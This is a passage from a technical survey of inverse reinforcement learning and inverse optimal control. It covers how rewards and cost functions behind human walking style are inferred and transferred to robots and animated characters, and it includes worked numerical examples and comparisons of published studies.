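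The mistake needn't be this large. With these rewards, short steps become the better choice once more than one long step in 25 ends in a stumble. If a stumble had a reward of −99, one in 250 would be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the inferred reward with a version of the STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1. However small the mistake in the dynamics, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5. The same holds for a mistake in the discount factor whenever actions affect what happens next. The theorems allow any reward function, including one with an enormous penalty for stumbling. They may not apply if the observer can narrow the plausible rewards to a set that includes the true one.

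Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful. A Boltzmann-rational walker with weights of 0.01 on speed and smoothness uses gait B on 33.4 per cent of her walks, and one with weights of −0.01 uses it on 33.3 per cent. Nobody could tell them apart from a realistic recording, although they rank the gaits in opposite orders. Confusing them hardly matters if the walker is nearly indifferent between the gaits, but it matters more if she has strong preferences and walks erratically.

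Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They too construct a bad case, in which a tiny change to the demonstrator's policy leads to a large error in the reward, but the change affects only the exact actions that happen to be in the recording. Real biases are unlikely to be so unlucky. If the assumed and true policies both satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × (divergence between the true and assumed policies).

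The divergence measures how far the assumed action probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c is larger when the reward can be inferred more precisely from actions. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so better models of people would reliably help. The condition is roughly that, as the reward for one option rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it, but they also give a simple navigation problem where it fails. In their tests on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including some with human players, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

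Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward, when potential shaping usually allows several, and that rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Both objections are fair, but a researcher with a few well-chosen features and a roughly correct model of the walker is probably closer to the favourable case than to the worst one.

However, a default model may not be even roughly correct. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared reward inference using the right model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead goes to a small reward because she doesn't see the larger one beyond it. An observer who assumes she looks further ahead concludes that the two rewards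 are worth nearly the same to her.

### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

A person can often recognise a better walk even if she can't produce it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used such judgements in a method called T-REX. Instead of looking for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal, it looks for one that explains why some are better than others. A neural network gives each state a reward, and J is the total over a demonstration. The model's probability that demonstration j ranks above demonstration i is

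exp(Jⱼ) / (exp(Jᵢ) + exp(Jⱼ)).

Training raises this probability for the pairs in the ranking. A single strict ranking rules out a reward of zero everywhere. To get more training data from a few demonstrations, the method compares random fragments of them and labels each pair according to the ranking of the full demonstrations. Some of these labels are wrong because a poor walk can contain a good stretch.

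Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning program at successive stages of its training, and the researchers used the true reward to rank them. Across these tasks and a set of Atari games, the learned policies often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration, whereas earlier methods rarely did much better than their demonstrators. But no person demonstrated the robots' movements or judged which were better, and there was an obvious way to improve on the demonstrations, which was to move faster.

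Style often has no such direction. If a walker ranks her walks at speeds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 from worst to best, a reward that keeps rising with speed fits the ranking, and so does one that peaks at 0.8. T-REX may learn the first when she wants the second. The ranking also depends on what the person was asked to judge. *SLOT-V* (2022) adapted T-REX to robot motions ranked by legibility, or how easily an observer can tell what the robot is about to do. People ranking legibility are judging the robot's motion, but a person ranking her own walks may be judging how her knee felt.

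A more recent method doesn't need a ranking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* asks the researcher to declare, for each demonstrator, the largest amount ε by which her behaviour could fall short of the best possible. Each declaration becomes a linear constraint on the reward:

(best achievable value) − (demonstrator's value) ≤ ε.

The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every constraint. Suppose one walker uses gait A, another uses gait C, and both have the same reward, whose speed and smoothness weights add up to 1. If each walker's gait falls short of the best possible reward by at most 0.2, the first walker's choice requires a speed weight of at least 0.43, and the second's requires at most 0.57. Gait B is best for every weight in that range, although neither walker used it.

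The result depends heavily on the declared bounds. With ε = 0.1, no weights satisfy both constraints, so either the bound is too strict or the walkers don't share a reward. With ε = 0.4, the speed weight could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.79, and any of the three gaits could be best. The researcher has to choose ε, and that choice is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If no one knows the right value, the paper suggests starting with a loose bound and tightening it gradually.

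When the bounds are correct, adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. The paper proves that even if every demonstrator is poor, the set can approach the rewards that make the ideal behaviour optimal, as long as the demonstrators' behaviour jointly excludes the wrong rewards. In one test, 20 simulated demonstrators each knew one of 20 shortcuts on a grid. Under the learned reward, the true best policy fell short of optimal by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. With a maximum entropy method, the shortfall stayed near 0.55. The new method also did better in a second test, in which a language model learned to use arithmetic tools. Neither test involved human movement, and people with different tastes in walking would violate the assumption that demonstrators share a reward.

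### Her knee and the robot's legs

A person with a sore knee may not be an imperfect demonstrator at all. Suppose she would like to take steps of 0.7 metres but long steps hurt, and her cost for a step of x metres is

(x − 0.7)² + 0.4x².

The second term is the pain in her knee. The cost is lowest with steps of 0.5 metres, which is how she walks. She has made no mistake, so even a perfect model of her planning would only recover this cost, including the pain term. But the robot has no knee pain. If its legs were otherwise like hers, dropping the second term would give it steps of 0.7 metres.

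An observer can't separate the two terms, because the total cost equals 1.4(x − 0.5)² + 0.14, which could also belong to someone who simply likes steps of half a metre. The two descriptions predict exactly the same walk and differ only in what they imply for a robot.

Pain is also only one possible reason for the short steps:

- **A cost of her own body.** Long steps hurt or tire her. She would walk differently in another body.
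- **A limit of her body.** Her knee doesn't bend far enough for a longer step, so she never had the option. Leaving this out gives the observer the wrong set of choices. Skalse and Abate note that Freedman and colleagues found errors of this kind to be catastrophic in some cases.
- **A habit.** Her knee healed last year, but she still walks as she did when it hurt. This is a fact about her planner, and she may not care about short steps at all.
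- **A wish about the robot.** She thinks that a robot with short steps looks calmer or is safer near her grandchildren, and she is walking that way to show it.

Only the last reason directly concerns the robot. Formally, she has one reward for her own movement and another for the robot's, and a recording of her ordinary walk depends only on the first. The two may overlap, since someone who walks quietly because she dislikes noise may want a quiet robot too. But they may also conflict if, for example, she walks fast around the house but wants a heavy robot to move slowly.

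### Matching a different body

Even if she does want the robot to walk like her, someone has to decide what that means for a body with different proportions. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. Suppose her legs are 0.9 metres long and she takes two half-metre steps a second, so she moves at one metre a second. The robot's legs are 0.45 metres long. If it copies her step length, each step is longer than its legs. If it keeps her ratio of step to leg, its steps are 0.25 metres long, and at two steps a second it moves at half her speed. To keep up with her, it would need to take four of these steps a second, which may look frantic. Each version keeps some features of her walk and loses others, and the recording doesn't show which ones she cares about.

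Learning a reward makes the problem smaller, because the robot can find its own joint movements, but the features in the reward must still have a meaning for both bodies. Zhou and Dragan (2018) faced this with a robot arm in *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style*. They recorded an actress doing everyday tasks in happy and sad styles, and saw that she dipped her head when sad. The arm has no head, so they treated its gripper as the nearest equivalent and measured the gripper's height and angle. The actress also held her arms close to her body when sad and further out when happy, so they measured the gripper's distance from the robot's base.

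The weights on these features came from human judgements of the arm's own motions. For the sad style, they favoured a low, drooping gripper close to the base, which matched the actress. For the happy style, they favoured a high gripper, but the weight on its distance from the base was almost zero. The actress's outstretched arms apparently had no clear counterpart in the robot, although 16 judgements per style are too few to be sure. A robot that copied all of her features and weights might have stretched out its arm without looking any happier.

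### Walking and showing how to walk

The actress was performing for an audience, so her movements are different evidence from those of someone going about her day. Someone acting out a style chooses movements that will convey it, and she may exaggerate them to make the style clear. Her own comfort matters less than it would if she were just walking to the door and could move however suited her.

Researchers also have to consider what the performance was meant to convey. If they ask for a sad walk, they learn what she thinks sadness looks like, not that she wants a sad robot. An instruction such as "walk the way you would like the robot to walk beside you" comes much closer to her wishes, but her body still affects her performance. Suppose her usual step is 0.5 metres, she wants the robot to take steps of 0.7 metres, and she cares three times as much about showing this accurately as about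 walking as she usually does. Her best compromise is a step of (0.5 + 3 × 0.7)/4 = 0.65 metres. An observer who copies her step length will set the robot's steps 5 centimetres too short. If her knee can't manage more than 0.5 metres, the performance will be no different from her ordinary walk.

### Separating the explanations

More recordings of the same walk would not distinguish between the explanations for her short steps, but a few changes to the situation could. The table assumes that each explanation fully accounts for the short steps on its own.

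| Reason for short steps | Pain relief for a day | A request for one long step | Walking when no robot will copy her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Steps get longer | She can do it, but it hurts | Still short |
| Stiff joint | No change | She can't do it | Still short |
| Habit | Little change at first | She does it easily | Still short |
| Showing the robot | No change | She does it easily | Steps get longer |

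Each row has a different pattern, so the three tests together would identify the reason if there were only one. But knee pain often comes with stiffness, and a habit may outlast both, so a researcher would probably have to estimate how much each contributes.

If the answer is pain, stiffness or habit, the researcher knows to discount the short steps but still doesn't know what the person wants from the robot. To find out, the researcher has to vary the robot's movement without relying on her knee. She could watch the robot take short steps and long ones and say which she prefers. She could also steer it with a joystick, though this may replace one bodily limit with another. Hong and colleagues point out that people operating a robot arm may act suboptimally because they don't know the controls, which can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. A beginner might make the robot take short steps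 only because she is afraid of driving it into the furniture, so she should have time to practise before anyone records her.

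## Finding the costs behind recorded human walking

Researchers in biomechanics, computer animation and humanoid robotics have studied recorded walks for many years to find out what people minimise when they move. They usually call this inverse optimal control, and they work with a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Typical candidate costs are the torque at each joint and the time a trip takes.

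There is some reason to expect a cost function to fit human walking. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (Rebula, Schaal and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which healthy people used more energy when they had to change their usual step width, step length or arm swing. But that energy comes from the walker's own body, and she may not want a robot to save energy in the same way.

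### The two levels

The usual method solves one optimisation problem inside another. With φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the candidate costs of a movement x, and w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights, the two levels are:

Inner level: x*(w) = the movement that minimises w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …, subject to the dynamics and the task.

Outer level: find the weights w that minimise the distance between x*(w) and the recording.

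The woman with the sore knee had a cost of (x − 0.7)² + 0.4x² for a step of x metres. If an observer doesn't know the weight on pain, he can replace the 0.4 with an unknown b. The solution to the inner level is then a step of 0.7/(1 + b) metres. If he records steps of 0.4 and 0.6 metres, the closest single prediction is 0.5 metres, so the outer level returns b = 0.4.

For a real walk, x contains every joint angle at every moment, and the inner level has no formula. A computer has to search for the best movement again each time the outer level tries new weights. Papadopoulos, Bascetta and Ferretti, in *Generation of Human Walking Paths*, avoid this with a cheaper test. At the bottom of a valley the ground is level, and in the same way, a small change to an optimal movement doesn't change its cost to first order. If constraints cₖ(x) = 0 limit the movement, the condition is

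Σ wᵢ∇φᵢ(x) + Σ νₖ∇cₖ(x) = 0,

where ∇ is the slope in every direction and each multiplier νₖ measures how strongly a constraint holds the movement in place. These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions. The observer inserts the recorded movement and looks for the weights and multipliers that bring the left side closest to zero. Since both appear linearly, this is an ordinary least-squares problem, and he never has to solve the inner level.

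The test treats the recording as exact and the walker as only approximately optimal. It also doesn't distinguish a minimum of the cost from a maximum, because reversing the sign of every weight leaves the slope at zero. Requiring positive weights removes that ambiguity if the candidate costs are things people plausibly avoid.

A third method measures how much the cost of the recorded movement exceeds the lowest possible cost of doing the same task. Liu, Hertzmann and Popović (2005) used this idea in *Learning Physics-based Motion Style with Nonlinear Inverse Optimization* to estimate a walking style from a single short recording.

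If both recorded steps were 0.5 metres, all three methods would return b = 0.4. With steps of 0.4 and 0.6 metres they disagree slightly:

| What the observer minimises | Pain weight b | Predicted step |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the recorded steps | 0.40 | 0.50 m |
| Extra cost of the recorded steps | 0.37 | 0.51 m |
| Squared slope of the cost at the recorded steps | 0.35 | 0.52 m |

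For a step that is a given distance from the best one, the extra cost and the slope are both smaller when b is smaller. The second and third methods therefore favour a low b, even if it predicts slightly worse. If the observer left both weights free, these methods would favour zero for both, so he has to fix one weight or their sum.

### A style from three seconds of walking

The animated body that Liu and colleagues used has 18 parts, with 29 joint angles and six numbers for the position and orientation of the whole body. Each joint angle has five style parameters. One is a preference weight α, which sets how heavily the model penalizes using the muscles there. The other four describe the passive pull of tendons, ligaments and steadily tensed muscles, which the model treats as a damped spring. They are a rest angle, a stiffness on each side of it, and a damping coefficient. Two parameters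 for the springiness of the shoes bring the total to 147.

For any recorded movement and any set of parameters, the laws of motion give the torque that the muscles must have supplied:

muscle torque = torque the movement requires − torque from gravity, the ground, the shoes and the joint springs.

The cost of the movement is then

E = Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ (muscle torque at joint angle j and time t)²,

plus a heavy penalty if the body as a whole moves in a way that outside forces can't explain. The preference weights add up to 1. A low α makes a joint cheap to use, so the cheapest movement uses it more. A well-placed spring can have a similar effect, since the muscles pay nothing for the work it does.

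The method defines the task by footstep constraints, each of which holds a point on the foot at a spot on the floor for a set time. Step length and timing are therefore part of the task, and style is whatever the footsteps leave open, such as how the trunk leans and the arms swing. For the woman with the sore knee, the method would treat her short steps as given and infer her style from how the rest of her body moves.

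The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with equal preference weights, the average recorded pose as the rest pose, and spring settings that keep the muscle torques small.
2. Compute the cheapest movement for the current parameters and the recorded footsteps.
3. Change the parameters so that the recorded movement becomes cheaper and the computed one more expensive.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Step 3 requires the direction of parameter change in which the extra cost falls fastest. To find it, Liu and colleagues hold the computed movement fixed and calculate only how its cost depends on the 147 parameters. This is a good approximation for small parameter changes, because small changes in the movement barely affect the cost near its minimum. Changing each parameter in turn and recomputing the lowest-cost movement would have taken four to eight minutes per parameter, or about 15 hours for a single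 direction.

In the one-step example, the recorded step is 0.5 metres and the computed step, which has the lowest cost, is 0.7 metres when b = 0. Increasing b raises the cost of the recorded step at a rate of 0.5² = 0.25 and the cost of the computed step at a rate of 0.7² = 0.49, so the gap between their costs shrinks. At b = 0.4 the two steps are equal and the search stops.

This update resembles the one in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which compares the demonstrated features with those expected under the model. Liu and colleagues show that their objective is the limit of maximum likelihood when the walker makes no random errors. Likelihood is higher for parameters that give the recorded movement a much lower cost than the alternatives. This distinction disappears in the limit, because the extra cost is zero whether the recorded movement's cost is far below that of every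 alternative or only equal to the lowest.

Liu and colleagues learned each style from 50 to 90 frames, or two to three seconds of movement. This took four to six hours per style on a desktop computer of the time, and most of the improvement came in the first ten of 50 rounds. For a neutral walk, the recorded movement's final cost was about 6 per cent higher than that of the lowest-cost movement the solver found. Early tests that tried to match the movement directly, as in the standard outer level, failed completely. A small change in the parameters could change the best movement unpredictably, and the researchers had no reliable way to choose the next parameters to try.

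They also had to clean the recordings. Joint angles computed in the standard way looked accurate but contained tiny jitters, which implied unrealistic forces because force depends on acceleration. They therefore fitted a physically consistent movement to the markers on the actor's body before learning from it. This problem affects any method that infers torques from film, including the slope test.

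### Reusing the style

With the parameters fixed, Liu and colleagues could change the task or the body and compute a new movement. On a curved path, the character leaned into the turn. With a locked left knee and a stiffer left hip, she twisted her torso more to keep the same gait. When they put a three-kilogram suitcase in her right hand, she leaned left and swung that arm much less. A "sad" character carried the suitcase in front of her body, and a "happy" one swung it back and forth.

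To test their method, the researchers recorded an actor walking up a ramp and predicted the walk from a style learned on level ground. In both the real and predicted walks, the body leaned into the slope and used more force at each step, although the level recording contained neither feature. An alternative method, which adjusted the level walk to fit the new footsteps without modelling forces, produced no lean.

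This is good evidence that the physics carries over, but weaker evidence that style does. The footsteps came from the ramp recording, so the method didn't have to predict them, and Liu and colleagues compared the movements by eye. Most people lean into a slope, whatever their style. A more demanding test would be to predict how two people walk uphill and check whether each prediction fits its own person better than the other. Liu and colleagues computed uphill walks in two people's styles, but didn't report comparing them with how those two actually climbed.

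The parameters also conflate emotional state with properties of the body, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and a robot's designer would want to separate the two. A happy walk is probably not the way to cross a room with the least effort, yet the method assumes that it is and adjusts the muscles and springs to make it so. The method also treats running as a different style from walking, since the joints are stiffer. A character who walked with parameters learned from running looked tense, as if she were power-walking.

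Liu and colleagues leave open when a recording determines the parameters uniquely. An animator can use any set of parameters that produces a convincing movement, but an engineer who wants to keep the walker's preferences and replace her tendons with a robot's motors has to know which parameters describe the preferences and which describe the tendons. Liu and colleagues suspect that fitting several movements at once would help.

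### Costs that change with the body

Wampler, Popović and Popović, in *Generalizing Locomotion Style to New Animals With Inverse Optimal Regression*, fitted many animals at once. They took side-view videos of six birds and twelve quadrupeds walking from video-sharing sites, with animals ranging from a 300-gram roadrunner to a five-tonne elephant. They aimed to predict an animal's gait from its shape alone, including for animals that can't be filmed, such as dinosaurs.

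Wampler and colleagues' cost function has 36 parameters for a quadruped and 22 for a biped. Besides muscle preferences and joint springs, it includes terms for keeping the head steady and lifting the feet high enough not to trip. They began with torque alone and added terms until they could reproduce the gaits in their collection. The choice of terms is therefore partly a result of the fit, and reproducing the gaits of the same animals doesn't confirm that choice.

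They first tried the two-level method on each animal separately. It reproduced the gaits well, but the parameters jumped about from one animal to the next without any clear pattern. That is what one would expect if many different sets of parameters give nearly the same gait, and it makes averaging the parameters of two similar animals unreliable. They therefore fitted all the animals together, minimising

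Σᵢ [ distance between computed and filmed gait of animal i + β( ‖φᵢ − R(Aᵢ)‖² + r ) ].

Here φᵢ lists the parameters of animal i, and R(Aᵢ) predicts them from the animal's shape Aᵢ. The prediction is a weighted average of the other animals' parameters, with the most weight on animals of similar mass and proportions. The term r is large when these predictions are poor. A larger β puts more weight on parameters that vary smoothly with shape and less on matching each film.

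To test the method, they left out one animal at a time and predicted its gait from the others. The errors below are on a custom scale that combines differences in joint angles, foot height and head movement.

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| One hand-chosen set of parameters for every animal | 0.495 |
| Parameters fitted separately, then averaged over similar animals | 0.473 |
| Movements averaged over similar animals, then made physically possible | 0.451 |
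| Parameters fitted together, then averaged over similar animals | 0.327 |
| Parameters fitted to the animal's own gait | 0.142 |

Fitting the animals together cut the average prediction error by almost a third compared with fitting them separately, but the predictions still had more than twice the error of parameters fitted to the animal itself. These averages leave out the cat and the emu, for which the separately fitted parameters produced no physically possible gait.

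The first row matters most for applying one body's walking costs to another, because a single set of parameters did worst of all. Wampler and colleagues chose that set by hand, and a fitted one might have done better, but their best method let the parameters change with the body. A designer who uses a person's walking costs for a robot half that person's size may therefore need to change the weights on those costs.

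Their method cannot directly calculate that change for a robot and depends on examples with similar bodies. A gazelle's predicted gait began to look wrong when they removed the three most similar animals, including the gazelle itself. For an extinct mammal with four times the mass of an elephant, the gait had fairly serious faults, and for a dinosaur with 20 times the mass, the method essentially failed. But a giraffe's gait stayed plausible even when they predicted it from very different animals.

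Robots pose a further problem because, unlike animals, they have no gait of their own to learn from, only whatever someone has programmed. The method also gives each body shape a single style, so it cannot represent two people of the same build who walk differently, or one person who walks differently on different days.

### Choosing a path across a room

Some studies model only the path a person takes, without the limbs. Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded about a thousand paths from seven people walking to a porch, which was placed at 12 positions and turned in 12 directions at each. Walking speeds ranged from 0.61 to 1.69 metres a second, yet people who walked at different speeds followed similar paths. The researchers therefore describe each path by the distance covered instead of by time. This leaves only the curvature for the walker to choose, which makes the inverse problem easier.

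By their measure, the resulting cost functions reproduced the paths considerably better than earlier ones did. The simplification removes speed, which is a drawback for anyone interested in style, because whether a robot hurries or strolls is probably among the first things a person notices about it. They add that human-like paths make humanoid robots more acceptable to people. This may be true, but recordings of how people walk can't test what people like to see.

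Maroger, Stasse and Watier (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control to Model Human Trajectories During Locomotion*, kept time in the model and allowed sideways steps. Ten volunteers walked to a table from ten places in the room, starting in four different orientations at each place, for a total of 400 walks of 0.6 to 5.5 metres. The model reduces a person to a point with a heading. She controls her forward acceleration u₁, sideways acceleration u₂ and turning acceleration u₃, and the inner level minimises

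The cost is ∫ (α₀ + α₁u₁² + α₂u₂² + α₃u₃² + α₄ψ²) dt plus a penalty for ending in the wrong place, facing the wrong way or still moving.

The first term penalises time. The angle ψ measures how far she faces away from the goal, and including it makes the best path to the table differ from the best path back, as it does for people. The outer level adjusts the weights to minimise the average distance from the recorded paths plus half the average error in pelvis orientation. Each run of the outer level took at least 36 hours.

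The part of the cost inside the integral came from earlier work by Katja Mombaur and others, who fitted it to recordings of people and then used the model to plan paths for HRP-2, a humanoid robot. According to Maroger and colleagues, Mombaur and her colleagues also tried adding terms for velocity and jerk, but these did not improve the model. Mombaur, Laumond and Yoshida (2010), in *An Optimal Control-Based Formulation to Determine Natural Locomotor Paths for Humanoid Robots*, also study how people form their paths in order to build planners for humanoids.

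Both fits used the same five costs but gave very different weights. The last column rescales the new weights so that time has a weight of 1, as in the earlier fit.

| Cost | Earlier weights | New weights | New weights, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 7.87 | 1 |
| Forward acceleration | 1.2 | 4.00 | 0.51 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.7 | 20.15 | 2.56 |
| Turning acceleration | 1.7 | 0.000001 | about 0 |
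| Facing away from the goal | 5.2 | 10.00 | 1.27 |

The earlier fit gave sideways acceleration about half the weight of forward acceleration, while the new fit gives it five times the weight. Maroger and colleagues don't know why the weights differ so much, but suggest the cause may be the different solver or the shorter distances in the earlier experiment, which did not exceed 3.5 metres. Another possible cause is the penalty at the end of the path, which replaced a strict requirement to reach the goal.

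The researchers think the weight on turning is probably near zero because the other terms already account for turning, not because turning has no cost for people. If so, changing this weight would barely affect the fit. Their reading of the sideways weight is less convincing. They take its size to show how important sideways steps are, but a high weight penalizes such steps, so the model uses them sparingly.

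The new weights reproduce the average path well. The computed paths were a mean of 7.7 centimetres from the average human path, while the individual walks were 10.7 centimetres from it. In the group's earlier studies, a similar model with the old weights was off by about 20 centimetres. However, Maroger and colleagues tested the new weights on the same 40 average paths they had used to fit them, so these figures don't show how well the model predicts a walk from somewhere else in the room.

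The average also hides differences between people. Six of the ten walkers took paths that were statistically indistinguishable from one another, while the other four took distinct paths. The model describes the six well but doesn't fit everyone. Maroger and colleagues suggest fitting the weights to each person, but their method takes 36 hours per run, which is too slow for a robot working with someone new.

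When the surroundings limit where people can put their feet, a model of walking needs more than a path for the whole body. In *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach for the Transfer of Human Walking Motions*, Clever and Mombaur transfer walking in constrained environments from humans to humanoids using a simplified body model called a template. It describes a walk by the path of the centre of mass, the paths of the feet, the orientation of the upper body and the duration of each phase. Its legs have no knees and telescope to change length, with damped springs in the actuators.

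The same template can represent a person or a humanoid, with different parameters for each. This is a practical answer to the correspondence problem because both bodies have feet and a centre of mass, even if their knees are very different. The choice of template also determines in advance which parts of a walking style can be transferred to the robot. This template does not represent the knees, so it cannot capture a preference for how a walker bends them.

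### How errors move the weights

All of these studies judge a cost function mainly by the movement it produces. Rebula and colleagues checked the weights directly, which is possible only in a simulation. Their walker is two-dimensional, with a torso, two thighs and two shanks. It minimises a weighted sum of three costs: squared hip torque, squared knee torque and the rate at which the torques change. They chose the weights, computed the best step, and gave only that step to the inverse method.

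Rebula and colleagues' method is close to Abbeel and Ng's loop, but it compares single steps instead of whole policies. After up to 25 rounds, it returns the weights that produced the step closest to the observed one. They then repeated the analysis with four kinds of error.

| Error in the analysis | Recovered weights | Match to the observed step |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within 1 per cent on average | Close |
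| Noise of 5 per cent in the recording | The least affected of the four | The worst |
| Legs 10 per cent too heavy in the model | Largest cost still correct | About ten times worse than with no error |
| Walking speed 10 per cent too high in the model | Largest cost still correct | About ten times worse than with no error |
| Three irrelevant costs added to the list | The most affected | About as close as with no error |

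The second and last rows show that a good match to the data is poor evidence that the weights are right. With a noisy recording, no physically possible step could match the data, but the method still recovered nearly the right weights. Rebula and colleagues think their method smooths away the noise when it first searches for feasible steps.

Including irrelevant costs for torso angle, step length and foot height caused trouble when the three true costs had equal weights. The search came close to the correct weights but moved on to a set that gave substantial weight to irrelevant costs, because that set matched the step slightly better. A researcher working with a real person would have seen an excellent fit and had no reason to doubt it.

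The results for leg mass and speed are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems about errors in the dynamics, which apply to any reward function. The walker here had only three costs, and each had a distinct effect on the step. Penalising hip torque more heavily, for example, cut the hip cost by 63 per cent and made the knee cost two and a half times as large. Using a few costs with distinct effects seems to make the weights less sensitive to moderate errors in the model, at least in a simulated walker with no muscles, ankles or feet.

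Many plausible costs overlap more than these do. Rebula and colleagues point out that force is proportional to acceleration, so a cost on changes in force is hard to tell from a cost on jerk. Squared torque and cubed torque are also closely related, and either may fit a single walk. They suggest penalising the number of costs used, which gives a shorter explanation but, as with sparse rewards, not necessarily the true one.

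A missing constraint can also distort the weights. When a person straightens her leg, bone and ligaments stop the knee from bending backwards, and her muscles do no work. Rebula and colleagues gave their walker a knee stop that adds nothing to the cost function, because otherwise the knee motor might have had to hold the knee, and that effort would have counted as a cost. If an observer leaves such a constraint out of his model, the method may explain its effects as a preference, for example by treating a stiff knee as a liking for straight legs.

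The observer can also make the reverse error by adding a constraint the walker never had, such as a fixed step length. He then treats her choice as a necessity, and the weights no longer reflect it. Liu and colleagues made this kind of decision when they treated footsteps as part of the task.

Rebula and colleagues recommend testing several combinations of constraints and costs, and keeping those that give consistent weights when the same person walks under different conditions. They also propose fitting a cost function to someone's level walking, using it to predict how that person would climb stairs, and comparing the prediction with the actual climb. A poor match would show that the weights were specific to level walking, and a designer would have little reason to trust them in a robot that has to use stairs.

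## Learning a style and reusing it in new surroundings

Designers need a learned reward mainly for settings where they have no demonstrations. Lee and Popović learned rewards for animated characters and used them on maps without demonstrations. A group at Georgia Tech used a reward learned on flat ground to train a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground. In both studies, the learned reward produced useful movement in the new setting, but neither study measured which movement people preferred.

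### Nine styles from short examples

Lee and Popović's characters move by playing clips that each show a person taking about one step, so the movement within a clip looks human whatever the reward is. A graph lists which clips can follow which. Style depends on which clips the character chooses and where it uses them. Lee and Popović learned three styles for each of three tasks.

| Task | Styles | Examples for each style |
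|---|---|---|
| Move in a given direction | Normal walking, walking backwards, running | Five, each five steps long |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | Normal, playful, watchful | Three |
| Avoid bombs in a narrow corridor | Relaxed, scared, procrastinating | About a minute of play, cut into pieces |

In the direction task, the demonstrator was a simple program. For normal walking, it could choose only from about a dozen hand-picked clips of forward walking, so a reward for progress was enough to make it walk normally. The learner had to produce the same behaviour from 500 clips in many styles, where a reward for progress alone would also have allowed running. Its eight features covered progress in the desired direction, the directions of the torso and head, and the first four powers of speed. A weighted sum of these powers can favour a moderate speed, like that of the second walker in the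 three-gait example. For instance, 1.3v − v² is highest when the speed v is 0.65.

In the obstacle task, the character keeps its distance from obstacles in the normal style, jumps over them in the playful style, and faces the nearest one while going around it in the watchful style. The features record the time taken and whether the character is in the goal region, jumping over an obstacle, jumping elsewhere or walking sideways. They also measure how close it is to obstacles and whether it faces the nearest one within 1.5 metres.

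Lee and Popović describe a human demonstrator only for the bomb task, in which a player steered the character with a game pad. Every three steps, a bomb dropped directly above the character and exploded six steps later. In the relaxed style, the character avoids sudden stops and running. In the scared style, it always runs for the safest place, and in the procrastinating style, it moves as little as possible and jumps clear at the last moment. Lee and Popović cut each recording into pieces because discounting would otherwise have given its later parts almost no influence. Like Abbeel and Ng's driver, the player was acting out each style, so the recordings don't show how the player would like characters to move.

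### Finding a single policy

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can return a random mixture of policies, such as one in which a character stands still or runs but never walks. Lee and Popović's convex algorithm instead searches for the single policy closest to the demonstrator. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its feature expectations. For any set of weights, the best policy is the point farthest in the direction of the weights. These best policies form the corners of a convex shape, and mixtures of them fill the inside. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stops once the demonstrator lies inside the shape formed by the corners it has found, even if none is near her.

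The convex algorithm keeps going:

1. Run Abbeel and Ng's algorithm until the policies it has found form a solid shape.
2. Choose a flat side of the shape, or facet, that the algorithm hasn't yet checked. If the demonstrator is inside the shape, take the facet nearest to her. If she is outside, take the one she lies farthest beyond.
3. Use the outward direction at right angles to that facet as the next weights, and solve the forward problem.
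4. If the resulting policy lies beyond the facet, add it as a new corner. If it doesn't, mark the facet as checked.
5. Stop when every unchecked facet is farther from the demonstrator than the closest policy found so far.

For the second walker, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stopped with gaits A and C because an equal mixture of them matched her. On a graph, the direction at right angles to the line joining A and C gives each feature a weight of 0.71. Gait B scores best with these weights. The new sides, from A to B and from B to C, lead to no further gaits, so the convex algorithm returns B.

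This is the closest policy among those that some reward makes optimal, but the robot may be able to produce a closer one. If the robot could copy her gait exactly, that gait would lie halfway between A and C. No weights on speed and smoothness would make it better than both, so the algorithm would still return B unless the engineer added a feature.

Lee and Popović prove that the search ends with the closest such policy if each action has only one possible result and the numbers of states and actions are finite. In practice, they stopped the search after a long time without improvement. For the procrastinating style, the closest policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm was about eight times as far from the player's feature expectations as the convex algorithm's policy. This comparison covers only one style, and the distance includes only the chosen features, so it doesn't measure how different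 the two characters would look to a viewer.

The search becomes impractical with many features because the number of facets can grow very quickly. For 200 policies, the worst case is on the order of 70 million facets with eight features and 3 × 10¹⁶ with twenty. Lee and Popović used only seven or eight features, so their searches spent almost no time on facets. They recommend Abbeel and Ng's algorithm when there are many more features.

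In the two-feature illustration, the acceptable weights covered only 6.7 degrees of a full circle. According to *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), the behaviour of humanoid robots is still highly sensitive to the choice and weighting of reward terms. This makes tuning by hand slow, but it helps an observer infer the weights, because an example rules out more possible weights when small changes in them alter the behaviour. In the three-gait example, seeing someone choose gait B narrows the possible weights to about 46 degrees of the circle.

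### New maps, corrections and blends

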